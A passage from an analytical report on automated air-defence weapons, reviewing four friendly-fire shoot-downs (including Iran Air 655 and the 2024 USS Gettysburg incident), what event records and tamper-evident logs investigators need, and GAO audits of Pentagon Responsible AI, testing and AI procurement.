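where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. With 0.70 and 0.85, n is about 118, or 236 operators in all, nearly ten times as many as in the aviator study. Showing each operator ten wrong labels would cut the number considerably, but by the third or fourth the operators would be looking for them.

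## Accident investigations and the records they relied on

Accident investigators often deal with long watches, rare faults and real threats, which experiments cannot easily reproduce. Official reports on four shoot-downs by American forces, one in 1988, two in 2003 and one in 2024, let readers compare the information that existed with the information that reached the people deciding whether to fire. Two of the cases involve Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground, and two involve Aegis, the naval system with rules that crews set. Nothing in the published reports suggests that a neural network contributed to any of the shoot-downs, so they are more useful for studying displays, settings and records than learned components.

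### A Tornado over Kuwait

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed its two crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which allow a reconstruction in four steps:

1. The Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars.
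2. A symbol on the crew's radar display indicated such a missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an identification query and received no reply.
4. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

The query is part of Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder automatically answers a radio signal with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen didn't know they needed to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

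The missing reply could therefore mean a missile or a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, but the symbol on the display represented only a missile. The crew also had little outside information, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

Patriot's programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms.

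The board recommended research into the transponder's failure modes and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning that worked for every type of failure. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials in the American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board, by contrast, listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, and several of the others concerned the procedures themselves.

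### The F/A-18 and the supervision of Patriot

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). Far less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, released a short summary of its review but kept the full report secret. The summary indicates that the system had classified the jet as an attacking ballistic missile, but it does not include the crew's view of events or how much time they had.

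Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a fuller account in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that a false ballistic-missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, and that this order caused the system to fire because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls in Patriot's use that spring. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

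The last figure shows how a low error rate can still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot wrongly engaged two aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven targets these figures cover, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. A crew told the first rate might trust the system completely, but it would probably double-check its targets if told that almost one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft.

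The panel recommended repairing the identification system, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, with changes to software, displays and training. SpaceNews reported this as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy. That fairly describes the third shortfall, but more operator control would not by itself have repaired a transponder or loaded missing codes.

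In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades at the US Army Research Laboratory, argued that the Army had automated engagements without preparing operators to supervise the automation. Crews practised console drills until they were routine, but didn't develop the expertise to judge when the software might be wrong. In his view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also thought people were badly suited to watching a screen through long quiet periods and then intervening within seconds. This is one specialist's interpretation, although the British board's findings on training support it.

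### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had second-by-second data from the ship's tapes. The flight lasted about seven minutes. Fogarty estimated that the captain decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. During that time, the captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns jammed.

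The first error was in identifying the airliner. An operator read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his console, but his identification device did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds it kept picking up signals from the area near the airport, which military aircraft also used. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from one of those aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer recorded only a civilian code for the airliner, but a crew member had already labeled it "F-14" on a large screen in front of the senior officers.

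The second error concerned altitude. In the last minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. On the tapes it climbed steadily until the missile hit it at 13,500 feet. The differences between memory and record were large:

| What a crew member recalled | What the ship's computer held |
|---|---|
| 12,000 feet at 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet |
| 7,700 feet at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet |
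| 10,000 feet and falling at 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots, during the engagement | 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots |

The correct altitude was available on small read-outs at individual consoles, but the four large screens could not show it in real time. The captain's chief air-defence adviser could have checked the read-out directly in front of him. Instead, he relied on reports from colleagues he trusted and passed them to the captain.

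Fogarty's team called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people convinced they faced an attacking fighter may have unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought that an operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. One crew member's figure of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the plane was falling towards the sea.

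The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a different explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had given the old number to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer correctly described the Navy jet, which was descending at 450 knots, and not the airliner. The 1988 timeline partly supports this, listing track 4474 in the final minutes as an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at no more than about 385. Fogarty ruled out a different mix-up, in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but did not discuss the possibility that someone asked about the airliner by its old number. A reused number would be the same type of fault as Gatepost's old approval for object 17.

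Reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it alone would have decided whether the captain fired, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

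The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an identification device that follows the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Secretary of Defense also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing drones and missiles at the ships that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation. Between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time, the cruiser fired two missiles. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet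 but did not fire at it.

Much of the information that could have prevented this was missing or unreliable. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours earlier that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown". *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, published by The War Zone, quotes the investigation's finding that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date displays. The people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

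After a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. A stop command as quick as Gatepost's would have made no difference until someone used it. The two launches had come within about a minute of each other, so even a much faster order might have been too late for the second jet.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It mentions neither the identification faults nor Link 16. Yet Navy officers told The War Zone that the IFF software problem had affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Investigators still held the captain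 responsible, partly because he could have understood the known faults and reduced their effects. That is reasonable for faults he knew about in general, but it doesn't excuse a system that left the watch team unaware of a failure that night.

### The losses of 2026

Two friendly-fire incidents in the Iran war have so far produced little evidence about displays or software. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on the night of 1 March, Washington time. All six crew members survived. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed people, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles. In early coverage, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti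 F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said it was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on.

On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, adds that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The investigation was still open on 6 December. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, also reports that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term covers errors as different as a mistyped limit and a misread display, so investigators will still need to record the specific cause.

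### Causes, and what a better display might have changed

A weapon can act outside its parameters because its software breaks a limit, someone set a limit wrongly, or a target was misidentified. These cases show that this can also happen because people misread or ignored a display.

| Case | Best-supported cause | Information the decision-makers lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria set too broadly, then a misidentified target | The aircraft's transponder had failed |
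| F/A-18, 2003 | Misidentified target; the public evidence is thin | Possibly that the system would fire by itself |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Misidentified target; correct display ignored or misread | The aircraft was climbing |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Misidentified target, after faults in identification and data sharing | IFF was not working |

No published finding establishes that software broke a limit in any of the four engagements. On the available evidence, a run-time monitor that enforced limits on range, area and time would probably have allowed all of them. The classified and redacted findings might change these conclusions.

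Whether a better display would have saved these aircraft is a matter of judgement. In the Tornado's case, showing the reasons behind the missile symbol might have helped, for example "Speed and descent match. No Mode 4 reply. Mode 1 codes not loaded." A crew with a minute could have read that and perhaps called the neighbouring battery. A countdown to the last safe moment to fire would have shown the crew how long they could wait. However, they believed a missile was coming at them, and their training favoured firing early. A rule forbidding any launch after an incomplete identification check would have been more dependable, but it would have left the battery undefended against a real missile until someone loaded the codes.

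Scharre's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown suggests a simple remedy, a prominent message such as "AUTOMATIC: will fire when launchers are ready". If the officer really meant only to prepare, this message would probably have prevented the launch, though too little is public to be more confident.

On Vincennes, an upward arrow beside the airliner's symbol would probably have shown that the reports of descent were mistaken, though it might not have stopped the launch, for the reasons Crowe gave. The map on the air-defence adviser's display also showed a 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was flying about three and a half nautical miles from the centre of the corridor, and the captain counted that distance as a sign of hostility. If the map had shown the corridor's full width, everyone could have seen that the aircraft was inside it.

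The most useful message on Gettysburg would have been "IFF unreliable: do not treat a missing reply as hostile", because it would have directly corrected the watch team's false belief. Its effect would have depended on how often crews had seen similar warnings, since people can learn to ignore warnings after several weeks of intermittent faults.

### The limits of case evidence

Four cases over 36 years are not a random sample and cannot provide an accident rate. Investigators begin with a loss, so they rarely study cases where a similar display helped someone hold fire. The public knows about the third jet that Gettysburg targeted only because the crew shot down another one. The U.S. Department of Defense report on Vincennes does give a rough idea of the surrounding activity. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two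 of those challenges were to commercial flights. But a challenge is not a near-accident, and the figures don't show how often a correct altitude reading changed a captain's mind.

Investigators also know the outcome. Once someone knows that a track was an airliner, the civilian code looks important and the other warnings look weak. Crist and Crowe read the same evidence but disagreed about one report that came seconds before the launch.

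Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, and the organisation investigating an accident often has a stake in the result. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions of the Gettysburg investigation, including those on accountability. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, although its radio warnings reproduced in the 1988 report placed it in international waters.

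### What an event record must hold

The Defense Science Board found that there was often "insufficient data" to establish the exact causes of the Patriot accidents. Fogarty's team had excellent radar data, knew what the computer held, and could reconstruct many operators' button presses. But they could not extract data from the Aegis display system, so they could not determine the console actions of the captain and his two closest advisers, or everything the captain had called up on his screen.

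For Gatepost, these gaps suggest the following record:

| Contents | Example | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, including missing ones | "Radar: 3.1 km. Identification query sent: no reply." | To separate "no reply" from "no query", as with the Tornado |
| Software and model version | "Software 4.2, network 17" | To find other units with the same fault, as after Gettysburg |
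| Settings in force, and who entered them | "Sector 030°–090°, automatic launch" | To check the settings against the commander's intentions |
| Each rule's result | "Range: pass. Signal: unknown." | To see which condition allowed the launch |
| Label and confidence | "Uncrewed aircraft, 62%" | To examine a learned component's mistake |
| Display state | The screen as the operator saw it | To judge whether the operator had a fair chance |
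| Operator actions and speech | "Hold pressed", with the voice recording | To replace memory with evidence, as Vincennes showed |
| Synchronised time | "02:14:05.2, error under 0.1 s" | To establish the order of events |

Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose Gatepost's console records a stop command at 02:14:07 and its launcher records a launch at 02:14:08. If the console's clock was right and the launcher's was three seconds fast, the launch happened at 02:14:05, before the operator pressed the button. Without that correction, the records would suggest that the launcher fired after the stop command. When two clocks may be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂ seconds, investigators can be sure of the order only if the recorded times differ by more than e₁ + e₂.

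Gatepost should keep such records for holds and cancelled launches as well as engagements. Programmers could then study near-accidents before anyone died and gain some of the evidence missing from accident reports.

### Making changes to the record visible

After the Vincennes accident, a courier took the ship's tapes to a naval laboratory, which signed for them. Such a record of who held the evidence is called a chain of custody. A digital log also needs protection against edits made before it is collected.

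One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, while even a tiny change almost certainly gives a different one. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ is the fingerprint of entry i, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value. Suppose someone changes the network's confidence from 62% to 95% after an accident. The codes in this example are invented:

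| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:13:50, object 21: uncrewed, 62% | A41C | 3B6E |
| 2 | 02:14:01, display: PERMITTED | 7F02 | 90D5 |
| 3 | 02:14:05, launch at object 21 | C9D8 | 1E47 |

The text of the second and third entries is unchanged, but their fingerprints differ because each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If the editor leaves the old fingerprints in place, an auditor who recalculates them will find the mismatch at entry 1. Real fingerprints are much longer. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters of this type, which makes it impractical to find a different text with the same fingerprint.

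An editor who controls the whole recorder could recalculate every fingerprint and leave a consistent false log. Gatepost should therefore send its latest fingerprint to a separate organisation, for example once a minute. If that organisation holds C9D8 and the log now ends in 1E47, someone has changed it. The stored copy would also reveal that the last entries had been deleted. Entries written since the last copy could still be changed or deleted without detection, and the method can't detect information that was false when recorded, such as a wrong range from a broken sensor.

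### The ethical black box and its problems in war

Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. Winfield and Jirotka stressed that the recorder must be accompanied by a process for investigating accidents. Aviation is safer because investigators with access and authority study the recordings, and because airlines and manufacturers act on the findings.

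A care-home robot usually survives an accident, so investigators can collect its recorder. Weapons create several further difficulties, starting with the amount of data. If Gatepost recorded ten objects ten times a second at 200 bytes each, the data from a six-hour watch would take up only 432 megabytes. Video at 5 megabytes a second would add 108 gigabytes. A base could store that easily, but a small interceptor could not send the video over a link that carries 1 megabyte a second. It could send the measurements and decisions first, then a few still images if capacity remained.

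An interceptor also destroys its own recorder when it works as intended. Gatepost makes its main decision before launch, so the launcher can keep a record of it. A long-range missile that selects its target beyond radio contact is harder to audit, because the evidence for the decision may exist only on board. Designers could fit a recorder that survives the impact, but somebody would still have to find it, possibly at sea or behind enemy lines.

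An enemy who finds the record first could learn the weapon's settings and known weaknesses. Encryption reduces this risk. The weapon can carry a key that only encrypts the data, while the decryption key stays at home. The armed force then has to protect the decryption key from loss as well as theft, because investigators can't read the record without it.

Classification can keep even an intact record from the people who should examine it. The British board said the US Army's open cooperation, including access to American witness statements, helped it form an accurate picture of the Tornado accident. Victims of a shoot-down by an unfriendly state could not count on such cooperation. A military could still give an outside body a classified log's fingerprints without disclosing the log's contents. A court or cleared inspector who obtained the log later, even years later, could then check that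 nobody had altered it since.

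## Audits and surveys of weapon programmes

Long before a weapon enters service, buyers and testers settle whether the supplier must build the event record that investigators will need, and whether the armed force will have the access to the network that programmers need to correct it. Much of the public evidence on how well they do this comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress. In 2026 the GAO published reports on AI purchases (April), the Pentagon's independent test office (June) and its "Responsible AI" programme (October).

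### Ten AI projects

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's effort to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, covering matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports a survey of ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the findings, lists them as five armed services, three agencies and two commands. Some of the projects recognised targets automatically, while others processed surveillance data or supported tactical decisions, so not all were weapons.

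NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. This is partly good news, because it means those teams had looked for risks. The four who had identified none may have had safe or very early projects, or they may not have looked hard enough.

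Four officials also said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that no requirements matched them. These projects may still have had safety requirements, since a team could set a strict limit on wrong labels without having read the 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are not binding in the way a department instruction is, and that some of the projects were at an early stage.

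Seven officials expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any. For an auditor, this is the most worrying of the three results. If an enemy started using a new type of drone, Gatepost's network might mislabel more objects than it did in tests, and only monitoring would reveal the change. Monitoring also needs staff, data links and money, which a team is unlikely to have arranged if its official doesn't know whether the monitoring will happen.

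The answers about governance were better. All ten components had taken at least one step to apply that tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, but only seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

### What ten answers can show

GAO cautions that its survey of ten projects, which it did not choose at random, cannot be generalised to the whole department. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random and found a problem in four, the 95% interval for the department would run from about 12% to 74%, or from 46 to 279 of the 378 counted projects.

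The totals also don't show how the answers overlap. The four projects without matching requirements may include all, some or none of the three whose monitoring was uncertain, so between four and seven projects had at least one of these two problems.

A small survey is better at showing that a problem exists than how common it is. If a department expects all its AI projects to follow certain tenets, one project that doesn't shows that the expectation has not been met. Unfavourable answers are fairly credible, because officials have little reason to invent shortcomings in their own projects. Favourable answers need more checking, because an official may sincerely expect, for example, continuous monitoring that the budget later omits.

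The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, several months before the Pentagon's new AI strategy, so it cannot measure the strategy's effects. The reported answers also concern management rather than displays or code, so a project could satisfy all six tenets on paper even if its operator's screen doesn't show the sector line.

According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent wrote that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on weapons takes place. An Air Force respondent wrote that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A programmer or tester in that position could not examine the network properly even if every rule favoured doing so.

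### Three of ten posts filled

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees the programme. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 only three were filled. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete.

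Under the plan, the services and agencies are responsible for reviewing the 378 projects, so these three people do not have to. But the services and agencies depend on the central office for guidance, tools and training. Several officials told GAO that more access to expertise would help them apply the tenets.

The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components said they had problems during that time that collaboration could have eased. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter specifying how often it must meet or who is responsible for what.

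In August 2025, the department also moved the AI office from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose job includes developing new technology. The people responsible for checking AI now report to that official. This could involve them in projects earlier, but it also puts them further from the department's leadership when they object to one. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, on the charter and on staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither as of 22 October.

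### The independent test office

Since 1983, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has judged whether new weapons work, independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts to 30. It had 126, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for authorised posts:

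| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The areas listed account for 89 of the 126 posts in May 2025. The other 37 may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. One of those units handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies and, judging by its name, was a likely place for expertise on AI. A ground-based system like Gatepost would probably fall under land warfare, which had recovered only one of the 15 posts it lost.

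The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per authorised post still rose, from about two to almost four. Staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, including some outside their expertise.

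The gap is widest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, or about 14%. It had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this oversight. The other 95 or so may still undergo tests, because each service has its own test organisation, but the independent office would not review whether the service had planned the right tests or interpreted the results fairly. Some of the office's staff feared that services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

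Rank also affects independence. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services, and lower-ranking staff took on their duties in addition to their own. A tester who wants to delay a popular weapon now has less authority, although the director told GAO that he was trying to upgrade the posts.

The cuts also interrupted access to test data. The office relies on a contractor to store the data, and GAO reports that a work stoppage on the support contract disrupted access for about two months. If Gatepost had shot down a light aircraft during that time, testers might have had trouble finding out whether anyone had ever tested it with one in haze.

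GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but no confirmed case. Much of the evidence comes from the testing office's remaining staff, who have an interest in larger budgets, although the staffing figures support their account. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will find fewer faults.

### Access starts with the contract

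A qualified auditor can still learn little without the right files. For Gatepost, the main ones would be:

| What the supplier hands over | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source code and the settings for building the program | Read the range and time rules, and confirm that the launcher runs that code |
| Training images, their labels and their origin | Look for missing conditions, such as light aircraft in fog |
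| The trained weights of every version in service | Repeat an engagement with the network that made the decision |
| Test results and a record of each change | See which faults the supplier knew about, and when |

The first and third rows differ in how reliably an auditor can reproduce the software. A launcher runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code. With the same compiler and settings, the auditor can often produce the machine code again and check that its fingerprint matches that of the code in the launcher. This check does not work for a network, because repeating the training may not produce the same model. The auditor therefore needs the file of weights, and someone must have kept the old versions.

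Under US defence purchasing rules, the government generally gets broad rights to software it paid to develop and narrower rights to software a company developed at its own expense. For commercial software, it usually accepts the supplier's standard licence. Even broad rights are of limited use if the contract did not separately require the company to hand over the source code or training data.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon, and 44 contracts and agreements. The sample is again too small to yield rates, but it shows how missing contract terms cause trouble later. Maven, a programme that finds potential targets in imagery for people to assess, began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted it quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly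 deliverables. They have since added performance measures and more specific terms on data rights to follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on those rights with lawyers and contracting staff, but still wanted more training afterwards.

Two civilian examples from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) apply as well to weapons. In one, officials used an existing contract to save time, so they could not require the supplier to test its model after the award. In the other, they could not share a model's damage assessments with partner agencies because they had not obtained the rights to do so at the start. An armed force with similar contract terms might be unable to give Gatepost's records to an outside investigator.

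Officials on the FEMA damage project also found that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document their findings. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record such lessons, and GAO recommended that each adopt one. The Pentagon agreed to do so.

Most of the contracts GAO assessed were for services, not products. With a service, the supplier may run and update the model, so the buyer may never hold the version that produced a particular output. This may be acceptable for an office chatbot, but a contract for a weapon should at least require the supplier to preserve each version and let investigators run it.

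Government-wide guidance from April 2025 usefully calls for agencies to test AI before and after buying it, using data that the supplier cannot access and that resemble the conditions of use. However, the guidance exempts national security systems, which by law include weapons, so the Pentagon would have to adopt such terms for weapons itself. The department has been slow to issue its own guidance. In 2023, GAO recommended that the services write their own rules for buying AI once department-wide guidance existed. According to GAO, the Navy was still waiting for that guidance in February 2025.

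Price can also weaken a buyer's position. Suppliers' proposals for software to help the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets included licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army was able to refuse, and did, because it had not yet committed itself. After installing one company's network in some 1,700 vehicles, it would have much less power to demand the training data.

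### Trade secrets, sealed hardware and frequent updates

A supplier may have spent years collecting and labelling images, and a rival who obtained them could copy the product cheaply. This is a good reason not to publish the data, but a weaker reason to withhold them from the customer's testers. The supplier could let cleared auditors examine the files on its own premises, or deposit copies with a third party that releases them after an accident. The contract should specify who decides whether an accident has occurred, because the supplier might prefer to classify the event as a malfunction.

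Testers who can run Gatepost's network on their own images can measure its errors in haze and repeat the masking tests without seeing the weights. They cannot switch off individual features or check whether the training images included gliders. Access to inputs and outputs is therefore a reasonable minimum for routine tests but a poor basis for explaining a fatal error.

Designers seal a weapon's electronics and encrypt its software so that an enemy who captures it cannot copy or alter them, but this anti-tamper protection can also keep out auditors. An auditor has to examine the software before the supplier seals the unit, and then needs proof that the unit still runs that version. Comparing the software's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the audited version helps, but an altered unit could report a false fingerprint. Authorised depot staff should therefore occasionally read the memory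 of a few units directly.

When developers release updates faster than reviewers can assess them, each review is out of date by the time it is finished. Suppose Gatepost's developers release a new network every two weeks and a full review takes six weeks. When reviewers finish with version 17, the base is already running version 20. More reviewers could cover every version, but each result would still arrive three versions late.

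The base could instead keep using version 17 until reviewers approve a later one, but it would miss any improvements in the meantime. Or reviewers could run a fixed set of tests on every version in two days and save the full review for every third one. The short tests should cover all the errors found so far, since a retrained network can lose an ability its predecessor had. Developers gradually start to train towards a test set that never changes, so reviewers should keep adding unseen images. Urgent repairs to written rules can follow a faster route because a programmer can see exactly which lines changed.

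When an AI tool writes code, the change record should also identify the tool and its version, the person who reviewed the code, and the tests the code passed. If such a tool wrote Gatepost's clock module, there may be no programmer who remembers why the module converts times as it does. Without those details, someone investigating the launch at 04:20 may find the faulty line but nobody who can explain how it got there.

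### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. It seeks an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. It also says that Responsible AI is to use models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Removing these outside restrictions does not by itself make the models more transparent to operators or auditors.

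Hegseth argued in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In November 2025 he had said of weapons in general, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The second statement describes a real trade-off, because a defence that is still in testing protects nobody and an enemy can change its drones before a committee can meet.

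GAO's own evidence supports part of this case. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed about buying AI said traditional purchasing was too slow for the technology, and senior staff at one said awarding a contract could take two years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also reports that the Pentagon considers modern testing crucial to delivering weapons faster, which suggests that thorough testing need not be slow.

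Hegseth's comparison is weak because it needs two estimates. Suppose six more months of tests would leave Gatepost's base open to 12 drone strikes that the system could have prevented, but the network would mislabel four crewed aircraft a year, and any of these errors could lead to a shoot-down. A commander can't weigh these dangers until someone has measured how often the network makes such errors. Cutting the test office makes that measurement less likely, so the department has decided to accept a risk whose size it doesn't know.

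Temporary limits can reduce the conflict. Gatepost could enter service early but fire automatically only at missiles, while the operator approved every shot at a supposed drone. The base would get some protection at once, and testers could widen the permissions as evidence accumulated. Many measures that help auditors, such as keeping old versions and listing training data as a deliverable, take little time, so the need for speed is a poor argument against them.

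The Pentagon originally justified Responsible AI partly as a way to adopt AI faster. According to GAO, the 2022 plan treats trust as a way to overcome hesitation about using it. If that is right, leaving seven of ten posts empty may also slow the department down, because commanders could refuse tools that nobody has properly checked.

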